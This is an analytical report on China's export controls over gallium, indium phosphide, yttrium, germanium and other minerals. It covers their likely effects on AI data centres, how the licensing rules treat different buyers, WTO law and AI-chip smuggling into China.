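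Light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several applications, according to USGS's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). Hard-drive magnets stay fairly cool, so they need little dysprosium, and data centres can instead store data on flash memory, which has no magnets. Replacing the magnets in a lithography machine would be much harder because a weaker motor would require a new design. But machines already in factories would keep working, so a magnet shortage would take longer to reduce chip production than a shortage of yttrium coatings or tungsten gas.

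### Gallium in power supplies

Electricity arrives at a data centre at thousands of volts, and several converters lower the voltage in stages to the one volt or so that a processor uses. Each contains transistors that rapidly switch the current on and off, and coils and capacitors that smooth the result. Faster switching allows smaller coils and capacitors, but a transistor wastes some energy every time it switches.

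Gallium nitride transistors waste less energy each time they switch than comparable silicon ones, so a converter can be smaller without running hotter. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (Intal and Ebong, 2026) describes this advantage as "stage-dependent rather than universal". Gallium nitride is best established at about 100 to 650 volts and high switching speeds. Silicon carbide is often better at higher voltages, and ordinary silicon is still competitive where space is less limited.

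A gallium shortage would therefore make power supplies larger or less efficient, but it would not cut off a data centre's power. At a site that draws one gigawatt, losing another percentage point of that power in conversion would waste 10 megawatts, enough to run several thousand accelerators. Space inside servers is also becoming scarcer. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold from 2020 to 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A manufacturer that has designed a crowded server around gallium nitride parts can't simply replace them with bulkier silicon ones.

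Gallium arsenide, the other important gallium compound, produces light for some short optical links. Its wafers are solid, so they contain much more gallium than the thin layer of gallium nitride that transistors usually have on a silicon wafer. Schnebele says that indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in infrared lasers at some wavelengths, but China controls indium phosphide too.

The IEA puts China's share of gallium refining at 95 percent, slightly below its 99 percent share of primary metal.

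### Indium and germanium in optical links

Thousands of accelerators training one model must constantly exchange data. At the speeds they need, copper cables work over only a few metres, so longer links send data as light through glass fibre. A transceiver at each end converts electrical signals into light and back.

Silicon can guide light and encode data on it, but it is very bad at producing light. When an electron in silicon loses energy, it usually has to exchange momentum with the crystal, and most of the energy becomes heat. Indium phosphide does not have this problem. Every silicon-based optical system now in production needs an indium phosphide laser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO says the indium phosphide shortage will become worse than memory*. Moving the optics into the same package as the processor does not remove the need for the laser.

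An 800-gigabit-per-second transceiver uses four of these lasers and a 1.6-terabit one uses eight, according to *The Indium Phosphide Squeeze*, from the newsletter abhayterminal. It forecasts that shipments of such transceivers will rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. At four lasers each, the 2026 shipments would need about 250 million lasers. The total could be higher because the faster transceivers use eight, or lower because some designs split one laser's light between several channels.

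China refined 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes of indium in 2025, or about 70 percent, according to *Indium* (Crangle, 2026). Most indium goes into transparent coatings for screens. Lasers need very little of it, but they need it as almost perfect crystal wafers.

Three companies supply over 90 percent of those wafers, according to the newsletter Global Semi Research. They are Sumitomo Electric and JX in Japan, and the American company AXT, which has a subsidiary in Beijing. The newsletter puts their combined capacity at about 1.3 million wafers a year but does not make the wafer size clear. If all the wafers were 100 millimetres across and 0.625 millimetres thick, they would contain about 24 tonnes of indium, or 2 percent of world output. Many wafers are smaller, so the true figure is probably lower, even allowing for some waste.

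The world therefore has plenty of indium for lasers, but getting enough wafers is difficult. MOFCOM's February 2025 controls cover indium phosphide and two compounds used to grow the laser's layers, but not ordinary indium metal. AXT needs a Chinese licence to export indium phosphide wafers from Beijing, while Sumitomo does not need one for wafers it makes in Japan. But Sumitomo could not quickly replace AXT's share of about 36 percent, because demand was already growing faster than production.

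Data-centre designers can partly replace indium phosphide lasers by placing more accelerators close together and connecting them with copper, or by using gallium arsenide lasers for links of up to about 100 metres. Nvidia plans to use both copper and optical links, according to Liu in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes. But copper cannot connect distant parts of a large data centre, and gallium arsenide lasers cannot replace indium phosphide ones on the longest or fastest links.

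The fibre itself contains germanium. Manufacturers add germanium dioxide to the glass core so that light travels more slowly there than in the surrounding glass. Light that strikes the boundary at a shallow angle then reflects back into the core and can travel for kilometres.

A standard optical fibre has a core about nine thousandths of a millimetre wide, and germanium dioxide makes up roughly 6 percent of the core's weight. One kilometre of fibre therefore contains less than a hundredth of a gram of germanium. A data centre with 100,000 kilometres of fibre would contain less than a kilogram, though the fibre manufacturer would have to buy more because some is lost during production.

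Sources disagree about China's share of germanium. Valverde-Carbonell put it at 91 percent of primary output, while PolicyRisk's *Germanium Metal (Semiconductor Grade)* gives 68 to 83 percent of refined supply. Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) gives no world total because few producers publish their output and the available estimates are hard to verify.

The IEA says there are few alternatives to germanium in high-performance fibre. Manufacturers can instead add fluorine to the outer glass, as they already do for some undersea cables, but this fibre is harder to make. A fibre maker would usually do better to pay more for germanium, because a kilometre of standard fibre contains less than five cents' worth at the 2025 average price of $4,100 per kilogram.

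### Graphite and antimony

Graphite forms the negative electrode in most lithium-ion batteries. Data centres use these batteries to keep running when the grid fails and to smooth out sudden changes in power use during AI training. China refines over 90 percent of the world's graphite, according to the IEA.

The IEA expects data centres to have about 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. If 25 gigawatts of batteries could run for one hour and used a kilogram of graphite per kilowatt-hour, they would contain 25,000 tonnes of graphite. About 400,000 electric cars contain the same amount, and that is a small fraction of the number sold each year. Data centres could also use lead-acid batteries and diesel generators for backup, although these are much worse at smoothing rapid changes in load.

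Antimony helps make plastics and circuit boards fire-resistant and strengthens the lead in some lead-acid batteries. Chipmakers also add tiny amounts of it to silicon to change how the silicon conducts electricity. China produces more than half of the world's antimony, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation, an American research organisation. There are other flame retardants and antimony-free lead-acid batteries, and chipmakers can add phosphorus or arsenic to silicon instead.

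### How much gallium does a large data centre need?

The IEA estimates that data-centre growth in 2030 could require up to 11 percent as much gallium as the world used in 2024. With a few assumptions, this gives an upper limit for a single site that draws an average of one gigawatt:

1. World production of primary gallium was 848 tonnes in 2024. If demand was about the same, 11 percent of it is 93 tonnes.
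2. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, an average increase of 93 terawatt-hours a year.
3. One gigawatt of continuous demand uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, so the increase equals about 10.6 gigawatts of new demand each year.
4. Dividing 93 tonnes by 10.6 gigawatts gives about 8.8 tonnes of gallium per gigawatt.

A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need about 1 percent of the 900 tonnes the world produced in 2025. At the record price of $1,850 per kilogram, the metal would cost about $16 million.

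The calculation leaves out recycled gallium and the replacement of old equipment. It also assumes that 2030 is an average year for growth, that the increase in electricity use comes from new capacity, and that every site needs the same amount per gigawatt. If growth in 2030 is faster than average, the amount per gigawatt will be lower.

Even as an upper limit, 8.8 tonnes looks far too high for power transistors alone. A layer of gallium nitride five thousandths of a millimetre thick on a 200-millimetre silicon wafer contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, so 8.8 tonnes would be enough for 11 million wafers, an implausible number for one site. Gallium arsenide, whose 150-millimetre wafers each contain about 30 grams of gallium, could account for some of the difference, as could manufacturing waste. But the IEA says it lacks detailed data on the components in data centres, and its 11 percent is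 the top of a range. A one-gigawatt site probably needs much less than 1 percent of world output.

### Why small quantities cut both ways

The amounts are so small that AI companies could afford very high prices. Even the 93 tonnes of gallium in the IEA's upper estimate would cost only $172 million at the record price. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA.

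Stockpiling should also be cheap. American companies used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025 and held 3.4 tonnes at the end of the year, according to Schnebele. That is about nine weeks' supply. Another year's supply would cost about $35 million at the record price and would fit in a small room.

An indium phosphide laser chip measuring 0.3 by 0.7 by 0.1 millimetres would weigh about a tenth of a milligram, so 250 million of them would weigh about 25 kilograms. But a manufacturer can rarely make a product with one part missing. If a module needs eight lasers and its maker has only seven, the maker can't finish the module. A data-centre operator without enough modules may then be unable to connect accelerators worth millions of dollars.

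Higher prices also do not quickly produce much more metal. No refinery will process much more aluminium or zinc ore to sell a little more gallium or germanium, so higher prices increase supply only where refineries already have the equipment to recover these metals or have time to install it. In the meantime, buyers compete for the existing supply, and some, such as defence buyers, care about price even less than AI companies do. One American THAAD missile-defence battery needs about 77 kilograms of gallium, according to Hart and Funaiole.

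Stockpiles work best for materials in a form that a factory can use immediately. A kilogram of indium metal does not help a laser maker that has run out of wafers, and a new supplier's wafers must pass months of tests before they go into a product. Nvidia responded to the laser shortage by financing production. In March 2026 it committed $2 billion to each of two suppliers and signed long-term agreements with them, according to TrendForce.

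### Which shortage would limit AI capacity most directly?

The following ranking is for a scenario in which China stops exporting one material, in all its controlled forms, for a year, and foreign manufacturers have a few months' stock. It is a judgement based on what each material is used for, what could replace it and how easily AI suppliers could outbid other buyers.

| Rank | Material | China's share | Likely effect on AI capacity |
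|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indium, as indium phosphide | About 70% of refined indium | Too few lasers to connect large clusters |
| 2 | Yttrium | Most production; no exact figure | Less output from chip factories as coatings wear out |
| 3 | Tungsten | 79% of mining; over 90% of processing capacity | Less output of processors and memory if gas plants run short |
| 4 | Gallium | 99% of primary metal | Bulkier, less efficient power supplies and fewer short-range lasers |
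| 5 | Magnet rare earths | 90% of processing | Delays to new chipmaking tools, drives and fans |
| 6 | Germanium | 68–91%, depending on the source | Mostly dearer fibre |
| 7 | Graphite | Over 90% of refining | Fewer or more expensive batteries |
| 8 | Antimony | More than half of production | Small cost increases |

The order of the first two is debatable. A complete and lasting shortage of yttrium would be worse, because it affects every advanced chip, including the processors and memory that accelerators need. But a chip factory needs little yttrium and can pay hundreds of times the normal price for it, while laser makers depend on a specialised wafer that was scarce even without a complete halt to Chinese exports. Indium would rank lower if designers found ways to use much more copper.

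Gallium ranks lower here than readers might expect from its fame. The IEA lists gallium, magnet rare earths, yttrium, graphite, tungsten and germanium among the highest-risk materials, but does not mention indium. Its assessment covers high-tech industry, aerospace and defence together, and gallium is much harder to replace in a military radar than in a server's power supply. Gallium could become more important to AI if server racks grow so dense that silicon converters no longer fit.

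## Do China's worldwide licensing rules affect some buyers more than others?

Yes, but the difference varies widely by material. Chinese customs data show almost no gallium exports to the United States since 2023, even when the written rules were the same for American and German civilian buyers. American buyers had much less trouble with antimony, which reached them through Thailand and Mexico, and with rare earth magnets. Japan lost most of its supply of some materials in 2026 but kept buying others.

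Geopolitechs points out that officials distinguish between buyers mostly when they decide on licences, rather than in the text of the rules. Evidence of unequal effects therefore has to come from trade data, prices and company reports.

### Blunt or precise?

A worldwide licensing rule may put little pressure on any one country. If MOFCOM refuses an American buyer but approves a German one, the German buyer can resell to the American. If officials respond by cutting Germany's supply too, they raise the price for a buyer they did not mean to target. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research institute, argues that China's controls on gallium and germanium gave it little lasting leverage over the United States. Prices rose, but reported American consumption of gallium held steady, and metal still got through via third countries.

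Restrictions also encourage buyers to find other suppliers or use less of the restricted materials. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, calls China's leverage "self-eroding" for this reason. China's 2010 rare earth restrictions, for example, led to a surge of innovation abroad in using the metals more efficiently, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025).

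China may still be able to use a worldwide licensing rule against particular buyers, because officials can approve one buyer and delay another without announcing a target. RSIS notes that the opacity of the rules lets China tighten or loosen supply to suit its diplomacy. After the trade truce of May 2025, China eased its rare earth restrictions "only partially and selectively", according to a brief for the Global Security and Innovation Summit that used customs data for July.

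A refused buyer may also struggle to prove that China singled it out. After China's gallium exports fell 66 percent by value in 2023, The Manila Times (2024) reported explanations including weaker demand, higher prices and the time officials needed to review applications. It also quoted analysts who denied that the controls targeted any country.

### A model with two buyers

Which argument is right depends mainly on how easily buyers can resell the metal and how much China exports in total. A small model with invented numbers shows why.

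A German company and an American company each buy 10 tonnes of a metal from China every year at $400 per kilogram. Neither can easily do without it, so a price rise of $200 reduces each company's purchases by only one tonne:

q = 12 − p/200

*q* is the number of tonnes a company buys, and *p* is the price in dollars per kilogram. Recyclers outside China can supply another 6 tonnes in total, but only if the price is above $600 per kilogram. MOFCOM now introduces licences, approves the German company and refuses the American one.

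The cost to a buyer is the extra money it pays for the metal it still gets, plus the lost benefit of the metal it goes without. With this demand curve, this cost equals the price rise multiplied by the average of the old and new quantities.

| Situation | American buyer's price per kg | American buyer's supply | Cost to American buyer | Cost to German buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale is easy | $500 | 9.5 tonnes | $1.0 million | None |
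| End-user checks block resale | $1,200 | 6 tonnes | $6.4 million | None |
| China's total exports fall to 2 tonnes | $1,600 | 4 tonnes | $8.4 million | $6.0–8.4 million |

When resale is easy, the refusal is little more than a nuisance, because the American company can buy from a German dealer who charges an extra $100 per kilogram for freight, paperwork and risk.

If end-user checks stop the dealer, the American company has to rely on recyclers and bids the price of their 6 tonnes up to $1,200. The German company still pays $400 for Chinese metal, so the restrictions raise the price only for the American company.

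In the last case, China exports only 2 tonnes, all to the German company. The two companies compete for the recycled metal until each has 4 tonnes, and the price reaches $1,600. The German company's cost is $8.4 million if it pays that price for all its metal, or $6.0 million if its Chinese supplier still charges $400. The American company is worse off than before, but the German company is now hurt nearly as much.

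End-user checks barely matter in that last case. Each tonne of Chinese metal the German company uses leaves a tonne of recycled metal for someone else, so Chinese supply helps the American company even if none of that Chinese metal reaches the United States.

The cases also produce different price gaps. If end-user checks work, refused buyers pay much more than approved ones. If total exports collapse, the largest gap is between prices in China and prices everywhere else.

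### Gallium: a shortage for everyone outside China

China's gallium licensing rule, which took effect in August 2023, did not mention the United States. Sinolytics' *China's gallium exports* reports that China stopped direct gallium shipments to the United States after the rule took effect, while shipments to Germany, Japan and South Korea resumed within two to three months. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reports that MOFCOM first named the United States in a restriction on key minerals in December 2024. Direct gallium exports to the country had by then been at zero for over a year.

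*China's export controls are curbing critical mineral shipments to the world* reports that direct germanium exports to the United States also ended in 2023, and that direct antimony exports ended in September 2024, when licensing began. Exporters expected to wait months for licences, and longer if they were selling to American customers. Some may never have applied, since the United States was a fairly small market for Chinese gallium and applying took work. Even so, the worldwide licensing rule had already stopped most of the direct trade that the near-ban later targeted.

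Supply then fell for other countries too. China's exports of unwrought gallium (metal not yet shaped into products) were 94 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024 and had not recovered by spring 2026, according to Hart and Funaiole. The price reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times the price at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady.

This looks most like the model's last case. The price covers the whole market outside China, so it can't show whether American buyers paid more than German ones, but German buyers clearly did not keep their old supply at the old price. The licensing system also made it hard for them to hold reserves because, as Schnebele explains, every export needed a committed end use, so traders could not easily rebuild stocks outside China.

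#### Where did American gallium come from?

American imports of gallium metal grew in 2025, but China's share fell below 5 percent, from about 38 percent in 2022. Most of the rest came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, according to Hart and Funaiole, and was probably recycled.

Some Chinese metal also reached the United States under false labels. The head of Gallant Metals, an American company, said he bought about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation. Agents in China bought the metal from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. He wanted 500 kilograms a month but worried that larger shipments would attract attention. A year of shipments at the lower rate would equal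 about a tenth of America's recorded gallium imports in 2025.

Chinese and American customs data differ on when direct trade ended. China recorded almost no exports to the United States after 2023, while the United States recorded imports from China until March 2025, and then a single shipment of about 3 kilograms in July. One possible reason is that American officials record a product's origin, while Chinese officials record the destination the exporter declares. Gallium sold to a Korean trader and then to Texas could appear as an export to South Korea in the Chinese data and an import from China in the American data.

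Some of the apparent increase in American imports may also be double counting. Neo Performance Materials, a major supplier in North America, has plants in both Canada and the United States and probably moves gallium between them, so the same metal may cross the border more than once.

Takshashila Institution bases its claim that American industry escaped unharmed on reported gallium consumption, which Schnebele puts at about 19 tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. But the United States also imported 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers by gross weight in 2025, down from 152 tonnes the year before. Gallium arsenide is nearly half gallium, so those wafers would contain about 53 tonnes of the metal. Reported consumption evidently leaves out much of the gallium the country uses, so a steady figure is weak evidence that nobody ran short.

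### AXT's permits

The wafer maker AXT offers the clearest evidence of different treatment because it applied to the same government to ship similar products to several places. When AXT reported on the last quarter of 2025, its American gallium arsenide customers were still waiting for permits, unlike most of its customers in Asia and Europe. AXT explained that the Americans "are considered 'dual use' customers". But MOFCOM had already suspended the US clause, so American civilian buyers were formally on the same terms as German ones.

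North America's share of AXT's revenue fell from 6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while Europe's share rose from 11 to 21 percent, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026). Total revenue grew over the same period, and these shares imply that North American sales fell from about $1.2 million to $0.3 million while European sales rose from about $2.1 million to $5.6 million.

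These figures also include indium phosphide and germanium products, and customers' orders change for many reasons. But AXT's total gallium arsenide revenue rose to $7 million in the last quarter of 2025 from $5.4 million a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today, while its American customers were waiting for permits. A general collapse in exports therefore can't explain the company's results.

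AXT is only one company, and its American customers may do more military work than its European ones. If so, officials may have been judging customers by what they make rather than where they are. An American buyer with no military business would then have a fair chance of approval, but AXT's report of no approvals at all suggests that few such buyers had benefited.

### The White House claim and MOFCOM's suspension

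The White House had claimed that the truce in effect removed China's controls, but MOFCOM only suspended the US clause and returned exports to standard licensing, according to WorldECR's *China grants export exemptions for Nexperia, suspends US critical minerals ban* (2025). The White House's claim could still be right in practice if MOFCOM then approved nearly all applications, which partly happened with rare earths. Evenett's *Divide and Rule?* (2026), a study for Global Trade Alert, reports that in December 2025 MOFCOM said it was issuing general licences and approving civilian applications. The licences reportedly lasted a year, set a volume for each customer and mostly helped established buyers. EU officials said China was approving about 75 percent of applications, up from 50 percent in October.

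Nothing similar happened with gallium. Its price outside China kept rising. If the controls had disappeared in practice, traders could have bought the metal cheaply in China and sold it abroad until the two prices converged. Pillsbury mentions reports that China was considering a "validated end-user" system for American companies that do not supply the military, which would fall far short of removing the controls.

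### Why did gallium stay scarce?

Hart and Funaiole offer four possible explanations: slow officials, worries about military use, help for Chinese industry, and a wish to keep bargaining power. Some fit the evidence better than others, but Hart and Funaiole do not choose between them because outsiders can't see how MOFCOM makes its decisions.

Slow processing is one possible explanation, because MOFCOM's licensing system is fairly new and may have a large backlog. But a backlog should delay American and German applications alike, and AXT did get permits for Europe. Hart and Funaiole find this explanation less convincing the longer the delays last. A backlog may still account for part of the fall in total exports.

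Concern about military use fits AXT's experience well. Radar systems use gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, and China still bans exports to American military users. An official who approves a shipment that ends up in a missile battery could be in serious trouble, while refusing it does China little harm. Concern about the American military would explain the 94 percent fall in exports to everyone only if officials also feared that other buyers would resell the metal.

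The rules may be meant to help Chinese industry, since Chinese makers of gallium nitride chips can buy gallium for much less than their foreign rivals. That aim would explain the steady price in China and the low exports of raw metal. It would also explain why AXT could export wafers, since Chinese workers have already turned the metal into a more valuable product. But it gives officials no reason to refuse wafers to American customers in particular.

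China may treat buyers differently to gain bargaining power. It suspended the US clause for a limited time instead of repealing it, which suggests that it values the threat of restoring it. But this explanation is hard to test, because officials could use either a shortage or a sudden increase in supply to bargain. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reports that China exported gallium only to Japan in May 2026, the month of Trump's visit to Beijing. One month of data is too little to show whether the visit changed anything.

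Worries about military use probably explain most of China's refusals to license exports to American buyers, while industrial policy and fear of resale better explain the worldwide shortage. The result gives China bargaining power, whether or not officials planned it.

### Antimony and germanium

Antimony is closer to the model's case in which resale is easy. According to BNN Bloomberg, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. Both had become top-three markets for Chinese antimony.

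Much of this trade was between related companies. Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company, Youngsun & Essen, which had previously bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals. The shipping records do not prove that the antimony was Chinese, but it is hard to see where else so much could have come from.

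American imports of antimony oxide rose from 24,000 tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 39,000 tonnes in 2025, according to Klochko's *Antimony* (2026). But the average price of the metal more than doubled to $25 per pound. By November 2025 the price had fallen to $20.30 from a peak of $27.50 in June. Buyers of antimony metal have more alternative suppliers than buyers of gallium. Fastmarkets' *Antimony 2026* lists Tajikistan, India, Turkey and Mexico among the sellers, although production of the trioxide is still highly concentrated.

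China began a campaign against such resale in May 2025. Chinese companies can face prosecution if they do not check carefully who will end up using a metal, and serious smuggling cases can bring more than five years in prison. American buyers break no American law by taking part, so the risk falls mostly on the Chinese side.

During the campaign, Chinese exports of antimony and germanium fell to some of their lowest levels on record even as rare earth exports recovered, according to *China Still Keeps Antimony, Germanium Exports to a Strategic Trickle*. MOFCOM can make resale harder, but the main difficulty with using a worldwide rule against one country is that if MOFCOM can't tell an honest Thai buyer from a front for an American one, it has to refuse or delay both.

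Germanium falls between gallium and antimony. In the first nine months of 2025, China exported 7,520 kilograms of the metal, down from 36,656 kilograms in the same months of 2023, according to Tolcin. Russia, Belgium, Germany and Japan received 98 percent of the 2025 exports. Russia had the largest share, at 28 percent.

American imports of germanium metal fell by 67 percent that year to 7,000 kilograms, while imports of germanium dioxide, which come mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose to 17,000 kilograms. Combined imports fell by about a quarter. Fibre makers can often use the dioxide, but companies that grind infrared lenses need the metal, so the near-ban affected lens makers more. Tolcin thinks companies probably bought extra dioxide ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods, so the increase may be temporary.

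### Rare earths after the truce

Evenett compared China's exports of rare earth metals and magnets from November 2025 through April 2026 with those in the same six months of the previous four years. In the table, 100 is the average for those earlier six-month periods.

| Destination | Magnets | Neodymium metal |
|---|---|---|
| World | 125 | 131 |
| Japan | 150 | 86 |
| European Union | 136 | 103 |
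| South Korea | 129 | 95 |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 122 | 475 |
| United Kingdom | 96 | 3,200 |
| United States | 91 | 0 |

China exported more magnets to the world than in any earlier period, but fewer to the United States. Evenett sees a "whiff of divide and rule" in this and suggests that China may be punishing the United States for the 2025 trade war and rewarding other countries for restraint.

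The magnet figures alone are not strong evidence that the licensing rules affect some buyers more than others. The American shortfall was only 9 percent, and American tariffs may have reduced orders. Manufacturers can also import motors that already contain magnets. The differences in the neodymium figures are large, but the shipments are small and irregular. The British figure of 3,200 represents 8,000 kilograms, compared with an earlier average of 250 kilograms. The United States had also received no neodymium metal in at least one of the earlier periods.

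Yttrium exports offer stronger evidence of a difference between buyers. China sent no yttrium metal to the United States in those six months, although its worldwide exports of the metal were above average and it had sent the United States at least 1,000 kilograms in every earlier period. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation, since some semiconductor companies were short of yttrium by February 2026. But Evenett's data leave out oxides and other compounds, so they do not show how much yttrium oxide American buyers received.

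Total exports of some materials under China's controls have recovered much more than others. Sinolytics' *China's export controls* found that exports of magnets, molybdenum and scandium recovered to above their earlier levels. Exports of dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and tungsten recovered only partly, and those of antimony, tellurium and bismuth showed no sign of recovery. A buyer's difficulties therefore depend on which materials it needs as well as where it is.

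### Japan in 2026

Relations between China and Japan broke down after Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan in November 2025. In January 2026, China restricted exports to Japan without specifying the items (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). RSIS reports that MOFCOM barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities in February and to 20 more in June. MOFCOM also put another 20 on its watchlist in June, according to *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (China Daily, 2026).

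These lists openly name their targets, but the effects went well beyond the companies on them:

- **Gallium and germanium:** China suspended exports of both to Japan early in the year. It sent 6,000 kilograms of gallium in May, while germanium exports remained on hold.
- **Dysprosium and yttrium:** Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026 fell 82 percent from a year earlier, to 13 tonnes, and its yttrium imports fell 74 percent, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026).
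- **Tungsten carbide:** By July, China had sent none to Japan for six months, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*.
- **Magnets:** Exports to Japan fell 52 percent from a year earlier in July, while exports to the world fell less than 4 percent. In August the fall was 17 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

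Evenett's study found no support for the claim that China had cut Japan off, but the two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict. The study's data ended in April and included two months from before the January restrictions. It also counted metals and magnets but not compounds, and China's exports of rare earth compounds to Japan were down 48 percent in August. In early 2026, a Japanese carmaker could still buy Chinese magnets, but a Japanese magnet maker struggled to get dysprosium.

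Chinese officials may have chosen the materials for their military uses. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reports that the stalled exports were mainly related to the defence industry. But the same choice helps Chinese magnet makers against their Japanese rivals, so the trade figures are consistent with either motive.

Japan's case also shows that China does not always want to hide its target. In October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to a report that Japan had asked the United States for help with a possible yttrium shortage. Mao said the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). A government that wants another to change a policy has to make clear that the controls are tied to that policy,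 and an unexplained licensing delay may not do that.

### What have statistical studies found?

Little economic research directly compares destinations before and after each Chinese rule. Evenett's study comes closest, but it compares averages and does not control for tariffs or demand.

*Export restrictions and trade in critical mineral green products for clean energy* (2025) examined restrictions by many countries between 2009 and 2022 and found that exports of the affected products fell by an average of 11.8 percent. The period ends before China's gallium rule, and a worldwide average doesn't show which buyers lost the most. Chinese exports of gallium and germanium fell much further, which suggests that those controls were unusually severe.

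In a master's thesis, *Resource Dependence in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Weinforth (2026) tracked China's share of the European Union's spending on imported gallium and germanium before and after August 2023. Weinforth used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in something a policy affects with the change in something similar that it doesn't affect, so that events common to both cancel out. The comparison metals were indium and magnesium. China's share for gallium and germanium fell by about 24 percentage points relative to its share for indium and magnesium, with a larger fall for gallium than for germanium.

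The method works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the policy, and Weinforth's tests rejected that assumption. China's share of EU gallium imports had risen from 50 percent in 2018 to nearly 98 percent in 2022, so some decline was likely anyway. When Weinforth allowed for separate trends, the estimated long-term fall shrank from 29 points to 6, with a wide margin of error. She treats the results as descriptive and does not claim the licences caused the change. The results do suggest that even buyers China was willing to approve came to rely on it less.

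A better test would compare both countries and materials. For example, a researcher could take the change in China's gallium exports to the United States, subtract the change in its gallium exports to Germany, and then subtract the same difference for a metal without controls. The last step would remove the effect of anything that applied to all Chinese metal sales to the United States, such as a general tariff. Researchers would still need MOFCOM's licensing records, which are not public, to tell whether officials refused applications or exporters never applied.

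### Does world trade law allow this?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, limits export controls in several ways. Article I requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to treat all other members equally in exports as well as imports. Article XI forbids most export restrictions other than taxes, including those imposed through licences.

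The US clause of Announcement 46 appears to conflict with both articles, since it denies one member goods that others may buy. Worldwide licensing is less obviously illegal, but it could still break the rules. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan over its semiconductor export licences, because delays of up to three months amounted to a restriction. WTO judges have also held that Article I covers discrimination in practice, even if the rule names no country. A complaint about worldwide licensing would be harder to prove than one about the US clause, whose text is public, because the complaining government would have to show a pattern in decisions that MOFCOM does not publish and does not have to explain.

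In a similar case in 2014, the WTO ruled against China's export quotas and taxes on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, which China had defended partly as conservation measures. China now justifies its controls on national security grounds, which is a stronger defence. Article XXI lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military and emergencies in international relations.

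WTO panels and the United States disagree about how far that exception reaches. A panel decided in 2019 that judges may check whether an emergency exists, and panels rejected American security defences in 2022. The United States argues that each government may decide for itself. It uses that argument to defend its own chip controls, which sort countries into groups and which China challenged at the WTO in December 2022. An American complaint about gallium would therefore undermine the American position on chips.

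The United States also could not count on a final ruling. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a decision by appealing. Japan and the European Union are in a better position because they and China have joined an alternative appeals system. They would still have to overcome the security exception, and a case could take years, during which MOFCOM might change its licensing decisions many times.

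In *How export restrictions threaten economic security*, Bown (2025) suggests that countries that want to improve their security together should promise to limit export restrictions against one another. This could keep recycled gallium moving from Germany to the United States during a shortage, but it would not require China to approve an American buyer.

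## Do American chip rules reach Chinese buyers outside China?

American chip rules only partly reach Chinese buyers outside China. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China, and Chinese companies were legally renting perhaps as much computing power as those chips provided from data centres in other countries. The rules for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies are clearer, since a subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is. For a year, however, exporters had some reason to doubt that BIS was still enforcing them.

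Smuggling chips and renting them out overseas call for different remedies. More inspectors might catch a smuggler. But before November 2026, a Malaysian data centre could rent lawfully bought chips to a company in Hangzhou without breaking any American rule, so inspectors could not have stopped it.

### How many chips have smugglers moved into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

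Epoch AI bases its estimate on indictments and investigative reporting, which contain evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. It thinks the true total is probably higher because much smuggling goes undetected. The low end of its range, 290,000, is close to the documented amount, so it could be too high if the reports are wrong, for example if many of the missing chips turned up in a Malaysian data centre. The high end depends on the amount of undetected smuggling, which is even harder to judge.

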